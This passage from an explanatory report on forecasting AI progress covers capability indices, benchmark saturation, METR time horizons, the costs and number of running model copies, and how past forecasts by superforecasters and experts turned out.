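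The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change its result. Researchers therefore have to fix the scale themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It also gives a range for each of the other models, such as a 90% interval of about 145 to 149 for o3. The index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

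The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so it could have shown irregular progress. Ho and colleagues still found that the ability of the best models rose roughly in a straight line over time, by 0.55 of their units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). That yearly rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the published index, it is about 13 to 16 points, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the anchor. Epoch AI gives 14 points a year for the period since September 2024.

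Ability as measured by the index also rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute within three families of Meta's Llama models. On average, ten times the compute added 0.39 units, or roughly ten points on the published scale. If compute grows fivefold a year, that growth would account for about half of the annual gain and better methods for the rest. But the slope is uncertain, because each family had only four models and the gain from ten times the compute ranged from 0.28 to 0.46 units across the families.

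Ho and colleagues also tested how well a forecast made at the start of September 2024, just before reasoning models appeared, would have done. A straight line fitted to the frontier up to then slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They deliberately picked a difficult date, so the result is encouraging for one-year forecasts, though it doesn't test three-year ones.

### What a point on the index means

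The effect of one ECI point on a benchmark score depends on the benchmark's difficulty and slope, so a point has no fixed meaning in terms of tasks. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, the coding benchmark described earlier, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but ARC-AGI has a much steeper slope. The last row of the table assumes growth of 14 points a year.

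| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Time needed | 2.5 years | 11 months |

A ten-point gain on the index may barely change a model's score on a test that is far too easy or far too hard for current models. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that this needn't hold for other things people care about. When the index came out, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so equal steps on the index meant ever larger steps in task length. The spacing of the scale also depends partly on the assumption that scores follow a logistic curve.

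The expected scores can also be wrong for particular models. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, the formula explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. Claude models did better than it predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing problems in real software, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An analysis that Ho and colleagues cite, based on nearly the same data, found that two numbers explain most of the variation: general ability and "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

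A highly specialised model can have a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) even if it is very capable in its own field. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, which help with this problem. For example, a model can score 160 in mathematics and only 155 on the general index.

METR's time horizon is also little help in predicting which individual tasks a model will complete. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

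The differences between fields are much larger. METR (2026) reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. At one doubling every seven months, the horizon for computer use would take about three to four years to reach the current software horizon. A forecast of the software horizon therefore doesn't apply to computer use, even if both keep growing at the same rate.

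### How long benchmarks last

An index stays useful only if people keep supplying tests that current models find hard. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how many tests still separate the best models. They took 60 text-based benchmarks and compared the score of the top model with that of the fifth-best:

R = (top score − fifth score) / uncertainty of the difference

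saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index is close to one when the gap between the models is small compared with the uncertainty, and close to zero when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count an index of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks met that threshold.

This figure depends a lot on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate uncertainty. They treat a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. If the top model gets 91% on a 10,000-question test and the fifth gets 89%, counting the test as 100 questions gives a saturation index of 0.80. Counting all 10,000 gives an index of almost zero, because a two-point gap is then far larger than chance would produce. When they used the full number of questions, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands, though the ranking from least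 to most saturated changed little.

The index can also be high when the best models have similarly low scores. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and say it is often hard to distinguish from saturation. Unlike a test that models have nearly completed, a stagnant test may become useful again when developers find a better training method.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 55% were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old, but the trend in the index with age wasn't statistically significant. Neither keeping the questions secret nor asking for free-form answers instead of multiple choice made a clear difference, although only four of the benchmarks had secret questions. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula counts their scores as more precise.

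AI models saturated FrontierMath's hardest set of problems, Tier 4, particularly quickly, in about 14 months. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

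The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected edition with 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems may therefore have caused some of the early failures, but corrections alone could hardly explain a rise from 5% to a near-perfect score.

The general rate of progress wouldn't have been enough to predict this. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, going from 5% to 97.6% requires a gain of about 32 points in general capability, which would take more than two years at 14 points a year. Tier 4 must have had a steeper slope, or models must have improved faster at hard mathematics than in general. A forecaster in July 2025 had too few scores above zero to estimate Tier 4's slope.

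### The ceiling on METR's measurements

Time horizons have no maximum score, but METR can only measure them with the tasks it has. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracking page, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

The 50% point on a model's fitted curve is reliable only when there are many tasks on both sides of it. In METR's current set, 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. If a model succeeds at most of those, its curve crosses 50% at a length greater than that of nearly all the tasks, and the estimate depends on a few tasks and the assumed shape of the curve.

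Errors in the recorded task lengths tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the most capable models. In an analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, though it considers anything from zero to 60% possible.

A 30% error is only about half a doubling, so it would move a forecast date by about six weeks if horizons double every 89 days, or by three and a half months if they double every 207 days. A 60% error would move the date by four to nine months.

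Raising the ceiling is harder. To measure a horizon of one working month, METR would need many tasks of about that length, and timing several people on each task would take several person-months. If horizons keep doubling every few months, models could pass the new ceiling before the tasks were ready. Forecasters could still extend the trend, but nobody could check the forecasts directly.

### Scores on tests that don't exist yet

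Steve Newman raised a more basic difficulty in Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* in 2025. He argued that nobody could forecast benchmark scores for the AI systems of 2027 because nobody had yet built tests hard enough to challenge them. Extrapolating from scores on older tests doesn't help much, since progress on one test is a poor guide to progress on another. In 2013, he writes, someone could have estimated how well computers would recognise speech in 2015, but couldn't have foreseen that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

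An index that combines tests, such as the ECI, avoids part of this problem. A forecaster can predict that, if the current rate continues, the best model in three years will score about 42 points higher on the ECI than today's best, without knowing which tests will exist by then. Researchers can check this later by adding new tests and linking them to old ones through models scored on both.

Turning the forecast into a score on a new test is much harder. Suppose the best current model scores 2% on a test released this month. If the test has ARC-AGI's slope, models need about 19 more points to reach 50%, which takes 16 months at 14 points a year. If it has WeirdML's slope, they need about 49 points, which takes three and a half years. A score of 2% fits either slope. Ho and colleagues say they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most of the scores are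 still on the flat part of the curve. If a test hasn't been written yet, the forecaster has no scores to work from.

The index also relies on old and new tests measuring largely the same ability. If future tests measure skills that earlier ones barely covered, such as learning over several months or managing other people, the links between old and new tests will be weak, and a new model's position will depend on which tests Epoch AI includes. Even now, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. The current selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which makes their models look more capable than they are.

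METR avoids some of these assumptions by measuring every task by how long it takes a person, which would apply equally to a task invented in 2030. But the tasks still have to resemble the work people want to forecast. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", giving points for things like unclear goals and changing surroundings. The tasks averaged 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

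## What can be said about future systems without naming their skills?

Forecasters who can't tell which tasks AI will do in 2030 may still be able to describe how it will run. Whatever its skills, a future model will be software, so a company can copy it and run it on as many chips as it can pay for. Estimates of its speed, price and number of copies depend on hardware and markets, and don't require predicting which benchmarks it will pass.

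*What will GPT-2030 look like?* (Steinhardt, 2023) makes estimates for GPT2030, a hypothetical language model of 2030. Steinhardt thought people were surprised by new systems because they pictured the current best one plus whatever improvements felt reasonable. He instead extrapolated past rates of progress and adjusted for possible slowdowns and speedups. He forecast some named skills, such as programming and mathematics, but his other estimates don't depend on which skills the model has.

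| Property | Steinhardt's central estimate for 2030 | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of one copy | 5 times human speed | 0.5 to 20 times |
| Work the training compute could pay for | 1.8 million years at human speed | 0.4 to 10 million |
| Shared learning | 2,500 human years a day | none given |

The ranges cover the middle 50% of his probability distribution. He thinks they are probably too narrow because he considered only the main line of development.

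### How fast one copy works

Steinhardt estimated that humans think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, which is close to how fast they read and listen. In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote 370 words a minute, and the smaller GPT-3.5 wrote about 1,200.

The estimate of human thinking speed is uncertain, though. People think in fragments, and a study Steinhardt cites found that those fragments, expanded into full sentences, would come to about 4,200 words a minute. By that measure, a model running at his "five times human speed" would think less than half as fast as a person.

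He spent over ten hours studying trends in model size and chips, and remained very unsure whether larger models would slow systems down more than better hardware would speed them up. He chose a fivefold speedup partly because users would gain little from anything faster.

A company can also make each copy of a model faster by accepting less total output. To write a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and a single chip of 2020 could do this about 12 times a second for a model the size of GPT-3. Spreading the parameters over more chips gives each chip less to read, so each token comes sooner, but the chips get less work done overall. Steinhardt estimates that cutting total output by a factor of k makes each copy k² times faster. With k = 5, a copy goes from five to 125 times human speed and can do a person's eight-hour job in about four minutes.

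Actual speeds have gone down as well as up. A comment under *What will GPT-2030 look like?* reports that one GPT-4 version wrote about 3,000 tokens a minute soon after its release, six times the human rate, and later only about 1,200. Companies already run models faster than people read, so it is safe to predict that they will be able to in the future, but the speed they will choose to sell is much less certain.

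### How many copies

A company that has just trained a model has enough machines to run a great many copies of it. The calculation below uses the estimated training compute of Grok 4, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The other inputs are assumptions: a 100-day training run, a trillion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each token) and copies that each write 50 tokens a second.

A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the machines perform about 5.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a second. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter, or 2 × 10¹² FLOP, so each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. That gives

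copies = 5.8 × 10¹⁹ / 10¹⁴ ≈ 580,000

Each copy would write at six times the human rate Steinhardt uses. But chips are usually less efficient at writing text than at training, because they spend more time waiting for data from memory. At a tenth of their training efficiency, the machines could run 58,000 copies.

The formula C ≈ 6ND from the first section helps to project this number forward. Training costs 6N operations per token and writing costs 2N, so in the time a run takes, its machines could write three tokens for every token of training data:

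copies = 3D / (length of run × tokens per second)

Model size cancels out of this calculation, so for a given run length and writing speed, the number of copies depends only on the amount of training data, which is 83 trillion tokens in this example. If developers follow Hoffmann and colleagues and increase model size and data in equal proportion, each grows as the square root of compute, and so does the number of copies. If compute grows fivefold a year for three years, it increases by a factor of 125 and the number of copies by a factor of about 11, to 6.5 million.

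Errors in forecasting compute also have a smaller effect on the predicted number of copies, because that number grows with the square root of training compute. One of Steinhardt's sources estimated that the largest training run of 2030 would use between 5.1 × 10²⁶ and 3.0 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That range spans a factor of almost 6,000 in compute but only 77 in the number of copies.

Changes in training data could break this pattern. In Steinhardt's most pessimistic case, high-quality text runs out and datasets grow only eightfold between GPT-3 and 2030, instead of the 180-fold the square-root rule implied. Training on text written by models would have the opposite effect. If a model writes 32 solutions for every five that developers use in training, each one used takes as much computation as 8.4 passes through the model instead of three, so the company needs more machines for a model of the same size.

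Steinhardt converted training compute into the years of work a model could do with it, running around the clock at human speed. GPT-3's training compute was enough for about 3,400 years, and he guessed 130,000 for GPT-4. The 2026 model assumed above comes to about 950,000 years, more than half of the 1.8 million he estimated for 2030, with a twentieth of the compute he expected by then. That result depends on the assumed trillion parameters, and a model twice the size would halve it. His 2030 estimate is also rough, since multiplying out the steps he gives produces 1.4 million years instead of 1.8 million.

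Steinhardt is wrong to add that the copies could finish those 1.8 million years of work in 2.4 months because each runs at five times human speed. Running copies faster doesn't make the chips perform more operations. If training took a year, the same machines would need a year to do the work. He estimates elsewhere that they could run 1.5 million copies at human speed, which is equivalent to 300,000 at five times human speed or, by his own rule for trading copies for speed, only 2,400 at 125 times.

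A company could rent more machines. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that a frontier training run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing capacity, so all of that capacity could run about 40 times as many copies, or 23 million in this example. In October 2026, Epoch AI wrote that the data centres and chips companies are building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

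One developer could run tens of thousands of copies of a new model on the day it finishes training. This holds even if the calculation is off by a factor of ten, though no forecaster can give the number of copies to within a factor of two.

### What copies can learn from each other

Copies of a model have identical parameters, so a developer can combine what each has learned and send the update to all of them. Steinhardt assumed a million copies learning at human speed, which together would gain a million days of experience, or roughly 2,500 years, every day.

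*How much is 1.8 million years of work?*, a response to his essay, notes that the 1.8 million figure is basically speed multiplied by the number of copies. The figure therefore adds no independent evidence to the forecast, and errors in either estimate carry over to it.

It also needs the copies to learn usefully from their work. Steinhardt points out that developers already average updates over millions of examples with little loss of efficiency, up to a limit that depends on the task. But copies answering customers see whatever customers ask, much of it repetitive, while a person studying for 2,500 years could choose what to look into next. Developers will almost certainly still be able to copy a finished skill to every machine, but the idea that copies could gain thousands of years of useful experience in a day is much more speculative.

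### The falling price of a fixed ability

Once a model reaches some level of performance, cheaper models soon match it. Epoch AI tracked the lowest price per token at which a model could match earlier scores on six benchmarks. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens and scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. By December 2024, Microsoft's Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million tokens. On the fitted trend, the price of matching GPT-4's level fell 40-fold each year. For other levels, the price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and Epoch AI was unsure whether the fastest declines would last.

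Token prices can fall without answers getting cheaper, because reasoning models write many more tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues therefore multiplied token prices by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark in *The Price of Progress* (2025). Between April 2024 and late 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year among the models that offered the best value. On GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. They had too few results for SWE-bench Verified to establish that the cost had fallen at all.

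Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price per token at constant quality fell much more slowly, by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%), from January 2025 to July 2026. All of the decline came from new models that offered more ability at similar prices, and the price did not fall from January to July 2026.

The estimates differ partly because Zhu measured how price relates to ability across all the models on sale, while Gundlach and colleagues tracked the models offering the best value. But when Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fixed level of ability, the price still fell by just 37% a year at one level and 57% at a higher one. Prices may also have fallen more slowly in the later period Zhu studied. Zhu's estimate also depends on how ability is measured. Removing six benchmarks that might have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of models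 but cut the estimated fall from 40% to 29% a year.

In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, this estimate uses the cheapest way to complete a task across models, settings and token budgets. The two studies are hard to reconcile, because one would expect the cost per task to fall more slowly than the price per token. Zhu can't resolve the discrepancy. Zhu's data cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's estimate, and Zhu withdrew an earlier result on the price per completed task because the token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026.

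| Estimate | What it follows | Annual fall | Fall over three years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, GPT-4's level in science | Lowest price per token | 40-fold | 64,000-fold |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Lowest cost per task | 13-fold | 2,200-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark score | 5- to 10-fold | 125- to 1,000-fold |
| Zhu | Price per token across models on sale | 1.7-fold | 4.6-fold |

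A forecaster can be confident that an ability will get cheaper after it first appears, but can have almost no confidence in an estimate of how much cheaper it will be in three years.

The newest abilities have become more expensive to use. Ord notes that over the seven years of METR's trend, models grew about 4,000-fold and the number of tokens they wrote per task grew about 100,000-fold. METR's graph shows the length of tasks AI can do, but not how much the AI costs to run. Gundlach and colleagues found that running each new generation of models on benchmarks cost the same or more, even though the price of reaching any given score fell. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* argues in response to Ord that these costs may not be a lasting burden, because the cost of reaching a given ability drops so quickly. An ability may therefore be too expensive for most users when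 it first appears but affordable a year or two later.

### How soon anyone can download it

Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run these open-weight models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that they are a few months behind the most capable models.

Going by the release dates in Epoch AI's price data, an open-weight model matched GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond 13 months after GPT-4's release. The lag was eight months for GPT-4 Turbo and six for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which DeepSeek-V3 matched in December 2024. These are only three cases on one multiple-choice test, and a model can match another model's score there without matching it in longer, messier work.

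The lag also depends on a few companies' willingness to give away expensive models. If they stopped, the lag could grow to years within a single product cycle, so it is a less dependable basis for forecasts than the ease of copying software. Developers will still be unable to take back a model once people have downloaded it.

### Do automatically checkable tasks improve first?

Steinhardt also predicted that AI would most affect work that suits its strengths and needs only data that is quick to collect. The work would also come with automatic feedback or divide into subtasks that AI can do reliably. Mathematics fits well because it needs no experiments and a computer can check a formal proof. He expected GPT2030 to outcompete most professional mathematicians. In machine learning research, he thought AI would run the experiments while people still chose the direction and judged the results.

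AI systems will probably improve fastest at tasks whose results are easy to check. In reinforcement learning, a program can quickly mark millions of attempts at a coding problem, but nobody can do that for business strategies. Fifteen months after Steinhardt's essay, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, and progress in mathematics and programming sped up.

Capabilities emerged in a different order before developers relied on training with automatic rewards. GPT-3 could improvise fantasy stories in AI Dungeon but got one in five three-digit additions wrong, even though sums are far easier to check than stories. It had learned by imitating text, which favours fluent writing. The forecast that AI will be better at tasks that are easy to check therefore assumes that developers still depend on automatic rewards.

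Progress doesn't always accelerate on tasks that are easy to check. Computers mark WeirdML, for example, but Epoch AI found no acceleration on it. The evidence is also biased, because tasks that are easy to mark in training are easy to turn into benchmarks. Progress in giving advice or managing people could therefore go unnoticed for longer.

A broader version of the prediction is that digital work will advance faster than physical work. Epoch AI expects this in scientific research by 2030, since software and mathematics have fewer experimental bottlenecks. Such a forecast can be firm in drug development, where trials take so long that any drug approved by 2030 is probably already in development. Under current rules, AI is therefore unlikely to have contributed to an approved drug by then, however capable it becomes. But some digital work also lags, such as operating a computer by looking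 at the screen.

### Are these properties too general to plan by?

One could object that none of this helps a government decide what to prepare for. A health ministry needs to know whether AI will be able to design a dangerous virus, and it can't work that out from the price of tokens or the number of copies.

These properties help predict how quickly a skill will spread once one model has it. Suppose a new model can find a serious flaw in a bank's software for $1,000. Its developer could immediately run tens of thousands of copies, whereas training that many human specialists would take years. If open-weight models catch up in six months, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's science score, banks would have about half a year before anyone with enough chips could do the same without the developer's safeguards. After three years, the job would cost $8 if prices fell by a factor of five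 each year, or about $220 at Zhu's rate.

A regulator can do this calculation for a skill that nobody has thought of yet, and use it to decide how fast inspections, warnings and repairs must be. This works well at least for skills that people can use entirely on a computer. Skills that also need a laboratory will spread only as fast as people can get equipment and materials.

The regulator can't use the calculation to predict who will benefit. Steinhardt feared that fast, numerous copies would make AI a powerful tool for hackers, but banks could use the same copies to find and repair security flaws first. Which side gains more depends on how quickly banks install the repairs and how good the models are at hacking and at repair, so the regulator would still need a forecast of specific capabilities.

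## How have forecasts made one to five years ahead turned out?

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock saw respected analysts disagree about how the Cold War was going and what would come next, and he began to wonder what "expert" meant (Harford, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, 2026). He spent the next two decades collecting experts' predictions as probabilities and comparing them with what happened. His remark that accuracy declines towards chance at about five years comes from this work. A forecaster at chance gives, on average, no higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

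Skilled forecasters can predict somewhat further ahead. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. This eight-month advantage was measured on questions that all came due within a year, so it may not carry over to three-year forecasts.

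Accuracy also depends on the subject. The 25-year forecasts that Sempere cites came from Tetlock's later work on slow-moving variables. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked people which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, where accuracy also fell faster as the forecasts looked further ahead. Borders and the list of nuclear powers rarely change, which makes them easier to forecast over decades than AI, where test scores can double in a year.

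In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, looked for track records of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found it hard to learn much from them because most were too vague to score and few came with probabilities. He also seldom had a simple rule to compare them with, such as "nothing will change", so he couldn't tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult or obvious.

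Recent AI forecasts avoid some of these problems, because forecasters have given numbers for well-defined tests with deadlines a few years away.

### Benchmark scores from 2021 to 2025

In August 2021, Steinhardt, who later wrote the GPT2030 estimates, paid professional forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of secondary-school maths competition problems, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, close to the score they had forecast for three years later.

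Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google had trained further on scientific text, scored about 34% when it answered each problem once and 50% when it took the most common answer from many attempts. Even the lower score was far above what the forecasters had predicted. They also underestimated progress on MMLU but overestimated it on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

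The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They discussed their reasons in teams and forecast 172 quantities and events, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what AI went on to achieve, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

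| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Most of these forecasts came after Minerva's surprising result, yet the superforecasters still gave only a 9.3% chance to the MATH score that models later reached. All four outcomes came from better language models, so one wrong belief about how fast those models would improve could explain all four errors.

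The participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year to be captured directly from the air, and the experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

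Over all 38 questions, the superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everybody's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't beat extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly.

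### Forecasts of spending and compute

The XPT superforecasters did badly on inputs too, though these should be easier to forecast than test scores because training compute has a long and fairly steady record. Their median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had spent about $50 million training GPT-4 in August 2022. If that is right, Hadshar notes, the forecast for 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed in October 2022.

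Outsiders couldn't have known GPT-4's cost at the time, but the superforecasters' growth rate is harder to excuse. Their answers for 2024 and 2030 imply that spending on the largest training run would rise by 6% to 11% a year, whereas Epoch AI's range, based on past growth, was 34% to 91%. At the superforecasters' rates, $35 million would grow to about $50 million to $65 million by 2030, roughly what GPT-4 may already have cost.

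Many forecasters started from current training costs, which they thought had been stable at around $10 million for several years, and multiplied them by a modest factor. Teams argued that the growth in spending was unsustainable, that a shortage of data would keep models small, and that developers had been spending partly for status. Some unknowingly used outdated prices. Others expected competition between rich companies to push spending up, which is closer to what happened.

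The tournament's forecasters also underestimated how quickly efficiency would improve. Their forecasts imply that the compute needed to classify images to a fixed standard would halve every 1.6 years. Two months after the tournament, Epoch AI published an estimate, based on past data, that it was halving every nine months.

Errors like these can move a forecast of advanced AI by decades. With its default inputs, Epoch AI's model of when compute will be sufficient for transformative AI gives a median date of 2036. When Hadshar entered the superforecasters' figures for spending and efficiency, the median moved to 2065. The superforecasters themselves thought transformative AI was less likely than either version of the model implies, and gave a 3.75% chance that AI would make the world economy grow by more than 15% in a year by 2070.

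The forecasters would have done better by extending the trend in training compute. The growth rates that Epoch AI measured on data up to June 2020 predicted GPT-4's training compute to within about a factor of three. The forecasters distrusted that trend, and they had some reason to, because the much steeper trend of 2018 had broken down within two years.

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known compute-based forecast in 2020 at Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute transformative AI would take, using comparisons such as the human brain, and calculated when developers could afford it. Her median date was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says she was right about the importance of compute when many critics were wrong, but that her date was about 20 years too late.

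Part of the explanation could be that Cotra's inputs grew too slowly as well. For the period from 2025, she expected the price of compute to halve every 2.5 years, spending on the largest run to double every 2.5 years, and the compute needed for a given ability to halve every 2 to 3.5 years. If all three take 2.5 years, effective compute grows by

2^(3/2.5) ≈ 2.3 times a year

A millionfold increase takes about 17 years at that rate and six years at Korinek's rate of tenfold a year. Cotra said she had spent very little time on the efficiency forecast.

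Cotra forecast that the largest training run in 2025 would cost $1 billion, far above the superforecasters' figure for 2024. If GPT-4 cost $50 million and costs then rose 2.4-fold a year, as Cottier and colleagues estimated for the years since 2016, the largest run would have cost about $400 million at the end of 2024 and $1 billion a year later. These figures are extrapolations, since developers rarely publish what they spend, but they are much closer to Cotra's forecast than to the superforecasters'. By 2022, though, Cotra had become less confident that anyone would spend that much by 2025.

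### The LEAP panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began asking a standing group of experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public, for monthly forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes this panel, known as LEAP, which included 339 experts. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between people, and the rest from each person's own uncertainty.

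Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, compared forecasts with outcomes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. The table gives some of the forecasts he discusses.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
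| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, on METR's measure | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | AI passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, forecasting that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI corrected many faulty problems in June 2026, which probably raised the later score, but AI had already passed his 32% forecast before then.

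He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. On an S-shaped curve, steady progress multiplies the odds of success (successes divided by failures) by a constant factor. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a gain of two points and expects another two will forecast far too low once a model reaches the steep part of the curve.

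Forecasts about LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems divided into easy, medium and hard, are harder to score because sources give different outcomes. When its creators published the benchmark in June 2025, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones without outside tools. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* makes clear that the panel's question was about the hard problems.

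Todd forecast 23% for the end of 2026 and gives the score at the end of 2025 as 53%. If both numbers are for hard problems, models went from solving none to solving over half in about six months, and nearly everyone on the panel was badly wrong. If the 53% includes easier problems, it can't be compared with the forecast. FrontierMath is safer evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute also thinks recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

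The panel's view of how important AI will be has changed only a little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, panellists rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 in the first survey to 8.06 in the eighth. Such a small change may be reasonable, since higher benchmark scores don't necessarily mean a larger effect on society.

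### A famous unsolved problem

The largest forecasting error so far is in mathematics. The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In December 2024, it asked them when AI would solve a long-standing problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.

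The survey had 1,580 respondents, compared with 2,778 in the previous round, in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for people who had published at leading venues in 2023, and that about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

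In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that its AI agents had solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In this version, an outside force acts on the fluid, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Todd noted in October that nobody had formally validated the result and that doing so could take years.

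A second result soon gave firmer evidence. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a Millennium problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He had written it with Claude in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, a day later, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the statement and the proof were correct.

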